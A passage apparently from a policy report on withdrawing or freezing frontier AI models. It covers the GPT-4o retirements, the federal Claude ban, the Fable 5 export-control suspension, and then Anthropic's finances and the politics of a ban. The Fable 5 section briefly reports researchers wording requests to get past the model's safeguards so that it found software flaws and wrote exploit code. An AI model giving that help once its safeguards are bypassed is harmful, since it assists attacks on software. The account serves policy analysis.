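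Wu followed the protest for longer and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, about ten per account, between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 28 per cent said that nothing else could adequately replace it, and 11 per cent mentioned practical help or a shared working history. Among posts that made a demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, 42 per cent for access to the model, and about 1 per cent for compensation.

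These percentages are rough. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts, and has so far reported checks on only one of the three main classifications, using a sample of 200 posts. Both studies also leave out everyone who switched to GPT-5 without posting about it, so they can't show how common the protesters' feelings were.

Even after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, subscribers who picked it didn't always get it. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to another model partway through a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. In effect OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from some conversations while still listing it as an option. In about a fifth of the posts with demands, people objected to this or to other restrictions on the model's behaviour. A law that guaranteed users access to a frozen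 model would have to specify whether the provider could switch models in this way.

### Why the second retirement held

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days was not the ample notice Altman had promised, although users had known since August that the company wanted to retire the model. By Wu's count, posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported three days before the retirement that users were revolting, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

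The company said it had improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust their warmth. It also said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be 800,000 of the 800 million weekly users Altman had claimed in October, though the true number was probably lower because fewer people use ChatGPT on any given day than in a week. The percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it. Only paying subscribers could choose between models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers.

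OpenAI also had a safety reason for moving people off GPT-4o. Wu notes that the company had listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. If a model harms people by making them dependent on it, the people it harms may protest most strongly when it is withdrawn. Their distress is real, but in that case the strength of the protest is a poor guide to whether the withdrawal was a mistake.

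Business and education customers kept access to the model for another seven weeks inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 3 April as the final date.

GPT-4o stayed in the API after ChatGPT users lost it, but the version that remained was an older one, from November 2024. OpenAI removed the version used in ChatGPT, which it had offered developers as chatgpt-4o-latest, on 17 February, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that customers got about three months' notice of this removal. OpenAI had said it planned to bring the later improvements to a dated version, which developers could have relied on to stay the same, but Wu found that it never did. Somebody who moved to the API to keep a familiar companion would therefore have found a somewhat different one.

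The remaining versions leave the API in January 2027. In October 2026 a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that this shutdown came "without required notice". Other developers there have asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement behaves the same way, and one warned that losing an image model might break the visual identity of a game. These objections are practical, because a company that has tuned a product to one model's behavior has to redo some of that work even when the replacement scores higher on every test.

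### Claude in the US government

The federal government's attempt to remove Claude began as a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon maintained that it could use the model in any way it considered lawful. On 27 February 2026 President Trump wrote on his social network that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic products* (2026).

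PBS reports that Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude because the military had already built it into its platforms, while most other agencies had to stop at once. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, by the law firm Taft, describes a six-month phase-out for existing deployments, without limiting it to defence. If Taft's reading is right, civilian agencies already using Claude also had six months.

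Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and announced he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk to national security", a label the government had previously used against foreign companies. He said no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his statement would have applied to non-military work too. If the insurer in the earlier example had covered vehicles on an army base, it would have had to stop using Claude even for household claims.

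Anthropic sued in March, calling the measures unlawful punishment for protected speech. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the supply-chain designation and the ban on federal use, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude". Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her view that the measures instead seemed designed to punish the company.

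The ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Lin's order neither required the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products nor stopped it from moving to other providers, and that she had delayed the order for a week. After that, the government could not enforce the wider ban unless a higher court intervened. A separate, narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, and neither court had given a final judgment.

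Relations between Anthropic and the government had improved somewhat by the summer. At the end of June Anthropic said it had spent ten weeks working closely with several departments on an executive order about AI security. According to Agentpedia, an unofficial timeline and not a strong source, Trump told Axios on 19 June that he no longer considered the company a threat to national security. By then the government had taken a much more drastic step against one of Anthropic's models.

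Evidence about how hard it was to replace Claude is mostly indirect. GigaLaw's *Trump Orders U.S. Agencies to Stop Using Anthropic's Products* warned that the order could "vastly complicate" intelligence analysis and defence work, but this was a prediction. The six-month allowance is stronger evidence, because Trump accepted that the military needed that long to remove Anthropic's products even though he was angry with the company and wanted them gone. However, officials may have asked for more time than they needed, and part of the delay may reflect the security approvals that any new supplier requires. The judge also intervened only four weeks after the order, so the government had little time to find out whether six months was enough.

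A superintelligence ban would be less vulnerable to the objection that persuaded Lin, because it would apply to every developer rather than single out one that had criticised the government. But its scope could still matter in court. An order that only told agencies to buy from someone else would probably have survived, but the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from its private customers, which gave the company a much stronger case.

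### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls.

The controls required Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, but did not forbid use by American citizens. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the service. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, attributes the order to the Department of Commerce and counts 19 days until customers regained access on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, to 30 June.

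The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified flaws in software despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it repeated the tests with other models and that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also says every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result. According to Agentpedia, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, claimed that the company had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was and objected to what it called an opaque process.

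If Anthropic's tests were sound, the suspension did little to reduce this danger, since an attacker could get the same help from another model that was still on sale. It might still have been a reasonable precaution. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was better at attacking software than any other model, and officials could not know in the first few days whether the same trick would release those stronger abilities through Fable 5. But a regulator considering an order against one model should run the same test on its rivals. If they all fail, the regulator has to withdraw them all or find another remedy.

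During the suspension Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic and the testers needed to run the model to do this work, so an order to switch it off inside the company as well as outside would have made the repair much slower.

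The government also obtained promises about future models. Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to powerful models before release, to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* presents these promises as the reason the ban ended. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Italy's privacy authority had similarly used its block on ChatGPT to obtain changes from OpenAI that it could not easily have obtained while the service was running.

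Fable 5 was slightly less convenient to use after it returned. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers could use up to half of their plan's weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that date they had to pay for it with usage credits. TweakTown reports that subscribers got fewer included days than Anthropic had first offered.

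Anthropic's account contains no figures for lost sales or departing customers. Losses from disrupted work were probably small, because nobody had been able to use Fable 5 for more than three days and the order left the company's older models on sale. The insurer might have cancelled a planned trial and carried on with Opus 4.8. The suspension would have done much more damage a year later, after businesses had built Fable 5 into their products. It is therefore weak evidence of the damage from withdrawing an established model, and even weaker evidence of the damage from withdrawing all of them.

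### What the cases measure

In all three cases the people who lost a model could switch to another capable one.

| Withdrawal | Who decided | Notice | What users could switch to | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | GPT-5 | OpenAI restored it for paying users within days |
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | GPT-5.2 | The retirement held |
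| Claude from federal agencies, February 2026 | President Trump and Secretary Hegseth | Six months for the Pentagon, none for most agencies | Other companies' models | A judge blocked the ban after four weeks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Department of Commerce | None | Claude Opus 4.8 and rival models | Access returned after 19 days, with stricter filters |

The cases therefore show how much people lost by switching to another model. Most lost little enough that they moved to a newer model and stayed there. Some of those who protested about GPT-4o lost something they couldn't replace, but even they could still talk to other chatbots, which a general withdrawal would also take away.

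The protest of August 2025 shows that a small group can reverse a company's decision. Fewer than 400 accounts wrote the English-language posts in Lai's sample, though other users may have complained to OpenAI privately. It helped that the protesters were paying customers, that OpenAI could restore the model quickly, and that no law prevented it. A larger protest failed six months later. By then OpenAI had a replacement it considered good enough and could point to how few people still used GPT-4o.

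OpenAI wanted to retire GPT-4o, so the protesters had to oppose the company. If a government ordered OpenAI to withdraw its newest models, the company would want to keep selling them and could help its users organise. But OpenAI couldn't restore the models on its own, so it and its users would have to persuade a legislature, a regulator or a court. I expect their campaign would be much larger than #keep4o, because it would include people who use a model every day at work but aren't attached to any particular one.

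Advance notice seems to have helped, but OpenAI's two attempts differed in too many ways to prove it. By February 2026 users had had six months to get used to the idea, but they also had better replacements. The Fable 5 case shows more clearly why notice matters, because the provider needed it too. With a few weeks' warning, Anthropic might have built a way to check nationality and kept the service running for Americans. It had no warning, so a restriction on some users became a withdrawal from all of them. A law that let only licensed users keep a model would cause the same problem unless providers could identify those users on the first day. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls, which suggests that access for a short list of named customers is easier to arrange.

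If officials believe that attackers can already misuse a model, a month's notice before withdrawal gives those attackers another month to use it. As a compromise, the provider could restrict the dangerous uses immediately, as Anthropic's new classifier does, and give ordinary customers longer to leave. This only works if the provider can distinguish dangerous uses from ordinary ones fairly well.

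### Keeping the weights of a withdrawn model

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended, because both companies still had the weights and the computers to run them. Without the weights, they would have had to train the models again, which a treaty like MIRI's would forbid.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its released models, which is the most developed promise of this kind. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. OpenAI's published policy on retiring models specifies how much notice customers will get but contains no promise to keep the weights. Some #keep4o users wanted OpenAI to make such a promise or to release the weights so that they could run the model themselves, but these requests appeared in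 fewer than 4 per cent of the posts with demands in Wu's study.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, partly in case models have interests that matter morally. The company treats that possibility as speculative and has not promised to act on those preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic published a page of advice for them.

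Anthropic has gone further for one model. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers were especially fond of the model. The company has not promised to do the same for other models, because each extra model it serves adds to its costs. Storing weights is far cheaper, which is why Anthropic could promise to store all of them.

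This arrangement would suit a law that withdrew models from the general public but let researchers keep studying them. It would also give regulators older versions to return to. But a stored file is useful only if someone also keeps the software that runs it and can find suitable chips. Both will get harder to supply over time, particularly if a ban has shrunk the industry.

Anthropic's promise is also weak because it lasts only as long as the company does. A general withdrawal could put a developer out of business, and its weights would then be among the few valuable assets its creditors could sell. A law that relied on stored weights would need to name someone to take them over. It would also need to stop a developer from quietly restarting a model it still held, since a company that meant to break the ban could restore a model as quickly as Anthropic restored Fable 5. Encrypting the weights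 and dividing the key between the developer and the regulator would help with both problems, provided the developer had kept no other copy. Neither could then restart the model alone, and the regulator could pass the developer's part of the key to a new custodian if the company failed.

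## OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances under each rule

How hard OpenAI and Anthropic would resist a prohibition depends largely on how it would affect their finances. Outsiders can now estimate the effect on Anthropic fairly well from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and from an update a week later. OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft, and Sam Altman has said its listing won't come this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

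### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was $16.96 billion, a run rate of about $68 billion a year. The 2026 figures are unaudited, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

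Serving customers costs much less than they pay. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on inference for paying customers, keeping 85 cents of each dollar. A year earlier it kept 12 cents. Tom's Hardware calculates that marketing and fees to business partners reduce the 85 cents to 66. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude accounted for at least $5.9 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill.

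Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did.

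Anthropic sells subscriptions and API access. More than half of the customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year used both the API platform and at least one of Anthropic's own applications, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that almost half of first-half revenue came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time.

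Anthropic has much less freedom to cut spending. It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months. About half of the total is due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Arrangements without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

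Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and it should receive about $79.4 billion from the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. These three sums total about $237 billion, before any spending since September. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to staff, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

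In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and would end the year with a revenue run rate above $20 billion. Both numbers are out of date, but they suggest that OpenAI, like Anthropic but on a larger scale, signed for computers that it was counting on future customers to pay for.

### Which contracts Anthropic could cancel

The prospectus describes the largest contracts one by one. The table follows Tom's Hardware's summary of them.

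| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, leasing out Google-designed chips | About $161 billion | Five years from delivery | No, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
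| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract or fails to deliver |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the total for seven such agreements at $630 billion, of which Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent, or $441 billion. It would owe that money whether or not it used the computers.

The SpaceXAI contract is the main exception. At full delivery it will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, and Anthropic could end it within months of a ban. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's May prospectus, which listed a price of $1.25 billion a month and a right for either side to leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since agreed to pay two and a half times as much, so its flexible commitments have grown along with its fixed ones.

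A new law can release a company from a contract by destroying the contract's purpose. Anthropic could plausibly argue that a withdrawal had done this, though its suppliers could reply that the chips still had lawful uses. It would have almost no such argument under a freeze, because it would still be running Claude on the same chips. Legislators could settle this by writing a right to cancel into the ban.

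One financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the lenders would turn to Broadcom to cover the guaranteed debt. Amazon and Google might be more willing to renegotiate their contracts with Anthropic, since each also owns more than $100 billion of its shares and would lose from its bankruptcy.

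### Three cases worked through

A simple formula shows how much the contracts matter:

S = R × m − F

S is the yearly surplus and R is revenue. The margin, m, is the share of each dollar of revenue left after inference and other costs that vary with sales. F is the company's fixed costs, which it must pay however much it sells.

R is the run rate of $68 billion, and m is 0.66 because partners' fees also depend on sales. F has two parts. The first is staff and other overheads, which cost perhaps $10 billion a year. That rough estimate is third-quarter spending minus computing, partners' fees, marketing and the donation charge, multiplied by four. The second is committed computing that customers don't need. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for computing over the next 12 months. Inference for customers would use about $10 billion of that at present revenue. Since m already allows for that $10 billion,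 about $60 billion is left to count in F.

If revenue holds steady and Anthropic can't cancel anything, then:

S = $68 billion × 0.66 − ($10 billion + $60 billion) = −$25 billion

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The middle column assumes that 70 per cent of the computing due in the first year is locked in. That is Tully's figure for the contracts as a whole, and the figure for a single year could be quite different.

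| Rule and revenue | All computing contracts cancelled | 70% locked in | All locked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, revenue steady at $68 billion | +$35 billion | −$4 billion | −$25 billion |
| Freeze, revenue halved to $34 billion | +$12 billion | −$31 billion | −$52 billion |
| Withdrawal, no revenue | −$10 billion | −$59 billion | −$80 billion |

Under a freeze with steady revenue, the contracts make a difference of $60 billion a year, compared with less than $30 billion from halving revenue. A drafter assessing whether a freeze would bankrupt Anthropic should therefore look at its chip leases before its customers.

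The halved case assumes that half the customers leave, which also removes the cost of running inference for them. If the customers stay but prices halve, Anthropic must do the same inference for half the money. It would then be about $5 billion worse off with every contract cancelled.

Later years look harder. If the computing due between the end of the first year and December 2030 is spread evenly, it will cost almost $120 billion a year. Under a withdrawal with everything locked in, Anthropic would run out of cash during the third year. Under a freeze with everything locked in, it would need revenue of about $99 billion in the first year and $160 billion a year after that to cover its bills. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) similarly concludes that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup what it has promised to spend. Under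 a freeze, the company would still need that money but could no longer sell a better model to earn it.

Anthropic could respond by subletting chips or deferring deliveries. But a ban would stop frontier training at every developer on the same day, and training uses much of the industry's computing. Chip rents would probably fall sharply, just when Anthropic had the most chips to spare. Withdrawing today's models would lower rents further, because it would also end most inference.

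OpenAI may have a thinner margin than Anthropic. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, many of them for free, and serving a free user costs the same during a freeze as before it. Anthropic spent at most $640 million on free access in the first half of the year. OpenAI could respond by cutting free use, and fewer of those users would find a better alternative because every rival's model would be frozen too.

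### Whether the companies would profit without training

AI executives often say that only training makes their companies lose money. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was profitable on inference and would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training. A freeze would test this claim.

Anthropic's accounts support the claim for 2026. In the first half of the year, it had an operating loss of $693 million. It spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. Without that spending, it would have made an operating profit of about $5.2 billion, or 32 cents on each dollar of revenue. This estimate is cautious because it assumes every researcher stays on the payroll.

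In the first half of 2025, around the time of Altman's remark about OpenAI, Anthropic lost about $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.2 billion. By the same calculation, without the roughly $1.2 billion it spent on computing for training, research and internal use, it would still have lost about $900 million. Executives who made the claim about the whole industry in 2025 were therefore wrong about at least one large developer, though the claim has since become true.

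The claim is also rather misleading in normal conditions. Models released in the previous six months earned more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). A company that stopped training on its own would save money for a few months and then lose its customers to rivals that kept training. OnlyCFO therefore tries counting half of research and development as a cost of sales, which lowers the first-half margin from 85 per cent to about 55. The choice of half is arbitrary, but treating some research as a cost of keeping customers makes sense when rivals release a new model every few months.

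If a freeze bound every developer, no rival could release a better model, so Anthropic wouldn't need to train one to keep its customers, and the 85 per cent margin would be the more relevant figure. A freeze that applied only in the United States would not have this effect if customers could switch to better foreign models. The executives' claim is therefore closest to being true under a worldwide freeze.

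However, a company that stops training must still pay for the computers it bought for training. In the table, the freeze is profitable only when Anthropic can cancel most of its contracts, so "profitable without training" has to mean without the training contracts too.

### What would happen to revenue during a freeze

Revenue could well rise in the early years of a freeze, because many organisations have barely started to use the models that exist. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning roughly that existing customers were spending nine times as much as the year before. Better models caused some of this growth, but firms also need time to change how they work, and they would continue to do so even if the models stayed the same. An insurer,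 for example, might start with household claims and add motor claims two years later.

Anthropic would also have more computing capacity for these customers. It says demand has consistently exceeded its available computing. Serving customers takes at most 27 per cent of its computing, so ending most training could let it serve about three times as many requests without adding chips, if the chips used for training are suited to serving customers. A freeze that also capped total use would prevent this.

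Under a freeze, competition would pull prices down, because the leading companies would sell similar models year after year, with little but price, speed and software to distinguish them. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and negotiated discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue, Nolan reports. Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times. With an 85 per cent margin, prices could fall by 60 per cent and revenue would still be more than twice the cost of inference, if inference costs stayed the same.

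Nobody could lawfully train a new frontier model, which would limit the number of competitors. With only a handful of sellers, they might avoid undercutting one another. Published weights would make this harder, because anybody with enough chips can rent out a model such as Kimi K2.7 without having paid to train it. OpenAI and Anthropic could charge much more than those sellers only for work that published models do badly.

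Estimates of how quickly prices would fall differ, mainly because they measure different things. In March 2025 Epoch AI looked at the price per token, the fragment of text by which providers bill, for the cheapest model that could reach a given score. It found that the price had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Later that year Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured the cost of running a whole test and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for a given score. The per-task estimate is lower partly because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, which use more tokens per answer. The insurer pays for finished assessments, so the cost per task is the better guide to its bill.

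Anthropic reports much smaller reductions in cost per task. It says Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 about 25 per cent less than Fable 5 on typical work. These figures compare successive top models, whereas the researchers tracked the lowest cost of matching an earlier score.

None of these rates would carry over directly to a freeze, because much of the past price decline came from new, smaller models that matched older, larger ones. MIRI's limits on training and research should reduce this source of savings. Prices could still fall through cheaper chips, better software for running a fixed model, and lower margins for sellers. They would fall faster under the Sanders–Casar pause than under MIRI's limits, because new models below the pause's threshold could undercut the frozen ones.

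The companies would also lose some sales as their models aged. The training data of a model from 2026 doesn't cover the tax rules or programming tools of 2029. Providers can partly fix this by letting the model search the web or by giving it current documents, as the insurer already does with each claim. Programmers would probably notice the problem before insurers, and they are very important customers for Anthropic, whose early success came from its programming tool, Claude Code.

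Given these forces, $68 billion is a reasonable middle estimate of revenue for the first few years, though the actual figure could be much higher or lower. After that, revenue seems more likely to fall, because prices would keep dropping while fewer organisations remained to adopt a product that never improves.

### What shareholders would lose

Anthropic's shares are priced for growth that even a lenient freeze would prevent. In the best case in the table, revenue holds steady and every computing contract disappears. The business would then be worth $525 billion, or 15 times its surplus of $35 billion, which is a reasonable price for a company that no longer grows. Adding its $237 billion of cash gives about $760 billion, ignoring tax, which is half the company's value at the offer price. In the less favourable cases, the shares could be worth very little.

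Investors expect growth that depends on the research a superintelligence ban would forbid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. By his account, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The updated version adds that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

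Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't force it to fight a ban, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes between them and a trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models, and not to give in to business pressure. Having $237 billion in the bank makes that promise easier to keep. But Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may need to raise more money for its computers, so a falling share price would still matter to the founders.

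### What each rule would lead the companies to want

A freeze has some advantages for an established developer. It would end the expense of training a new model every few months and keep out newcomers. A binding freeze would also slow the whole industry at once, which the companies say they can't do alone. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators by itself but wants any slowdown to apply to every developer.

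Whether this is enough to make a company accept a freeze depends on its contracts. If most of them were cancelled, Anthropic could live on a steady surplus and might even defend the rule against newcomers who wanted it relaxed. But it would have to sell far more of the same model to survive if most of them stayed in force, so it would press for permission to serve unlimited requests, improve the harness freely and count more updates as safety fixes. A freeze is already weakest on these points. A company in financial trouble would also be the most tempted to use its idle chips for forbidden training.

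Drafters could therefore make a freeze more stable by giving developers a right to cancel computing contracts signed before the ban. Chip makers and cloud companies would object, since they would bear the loss, and some of them are much richer than their customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have conflicting interests, because they rent computers to Anthropic but also sell its models and own some of its shares.

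A withdrawal would leave the developers with no reason to cooperate. Even with every contract cancelled, Anthropic would lose money until it had dismissed its staff. It could survive on its cash for years, long enough to challenge the law in court and wait for a new legislature. Its allies would include lenders, chip makers, millions of customers and, since the listing, members of the public who own its shares. The companies could use that support and their money to gain political influence.

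A phase-out on a fixed timetable would fall in between. Two years of sales at the present rate and margin would bring in about $90 billion before fixed costs, though the SpaceXAI contract would end early in the first year. The company would also have a strong incentive to spend some of that money trying to get the deadline postponed.

### Paying for what a ban destroys

A government could weaken opposition to withdrawal by compensating the companies. Germany did this when it closed its nuclear power stations. In late 2010 it extended the lives of its reactors by an average of 12 years. A few months later, after the Fukushima accident, it reversed the decision and set closing dates that ran to 2022, and the owners sued.

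Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the nuclear phase-out was largely lawful, but that the state owed the owners some compensation for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension, and for some electricity that earlier law had allowed them to produce but they no longer could. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. In return they dropped their cases, including the Swedish company Vattenfall's case before an international tribunal.

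The settlement shows that a state can shut down a legal and profitable industry without paying for all the profit it would have made. The government paid compensation for the promises it broke, and it paid less because most of the reactors kept earning money during the long notice period. This supports a phase-out over an immediate withdrawal. The dispute took ten years to settle, so companies facing bankruptcy in the third year of a withdrawal would need a faster procedure.

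AI developers would have a weaker claim to compensation on the same reasoning. No government has promised them a number of years in which to sell a model. They also had warning. Anthropic's prospectus lists catastrophic or existential risks to humanity among its risk factors. The company's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by mid-2026, when proposals for a ban were already public. The claim would become stronger if a government issued licences and then revoked them, so the Sanders–Casar bill should state in advance that its charters can end without compensation.

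The Constitution requires the US government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, but courts have often allowed it to ban a harmful use without paying. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when Kansas prohibited alcohol. The Court has since been more generous to landowners whose property loses all its value. A claim over withdrawn model weights should be harder to win, because weights are not land and would keep some value if the developer could still use them for approved research.

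The largest difference from Germany is the amount of money involved. The $441 billion that Tully counts as impossible to cancel is more than a hundred times what Germany paid, and it covers only one developer. Compensating shareholders for Anthropic's full market value would cost over $1 trillion more. A government that wanted to offer some compensation could limit it to the cost of breaking computing contracts signed before a set date, such as the day the bill was introduced. It could also buy some of the chips, which would be expensive but, unlike paying shareholders, would give the state control of hardware that a rule-breaker would need.

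## The AI industry's political spending and the 2026 midterm elections

Compensation might soften AI companies' opposition to a ban, but they could still campaign against it. One argument for withdrawing today's models is that the income from selling them could pay for that campaign. Lobbying disclosures and the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provide some evidence on whether this argument is right.

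### How sales could wear a ban down

Under a freeze, a developer would have a steady income from its existing models and a strong wish to improve them. It could spend part of that income on lobbyists and campaign donations. Its customers might help. An insurer that uses a model, for example, would like it to make fewer mistakes. A legislator may listen more readily to an insurer that employs people in her district than to an AI company in San Francisco.

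Supporters of the ban would find it harder to organise than AI developers would. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group tend to leave campaigning to others, because everyone in the group benefits if the campaign succeeds, even those who did nothing. Suppose a looser limit on post-training would earn one developer $1 billion a year, and each of 260 million American adults would pay $10 a year to avoid the added risk. The public's loss, $2.6 billion a year, is larger than the developer's gain, but few people would give up a weekend to save $10. The developer could spend $50 million on lobbying and still keep most of its gain.

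A developer could weaken the ban without getting it repealed. It could ask for permission to make larger safety fixes, then for a higher limit on post-training, and later for an exemption for hospitals. Officials would hear mostly from the companies that wanted each change. After ten years, the ban might still be in force, but the models it was supposed to freeze could be much more capable.

Customers would be angriest in the first weeks after a withdrawal, when their software stopped working, and many would lose interest once they had rebuilt it. Political pressure would therefore be strongest at the start, whereas under a freeze it would be strongest later, as dependence on the models grew.

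### Why protected companies might defend a ban

Another tradition in economics suggests that the companies could come to defend the ban. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. One of his examples was American trucking, where federal licensing benefited established firms by restricting new ones.

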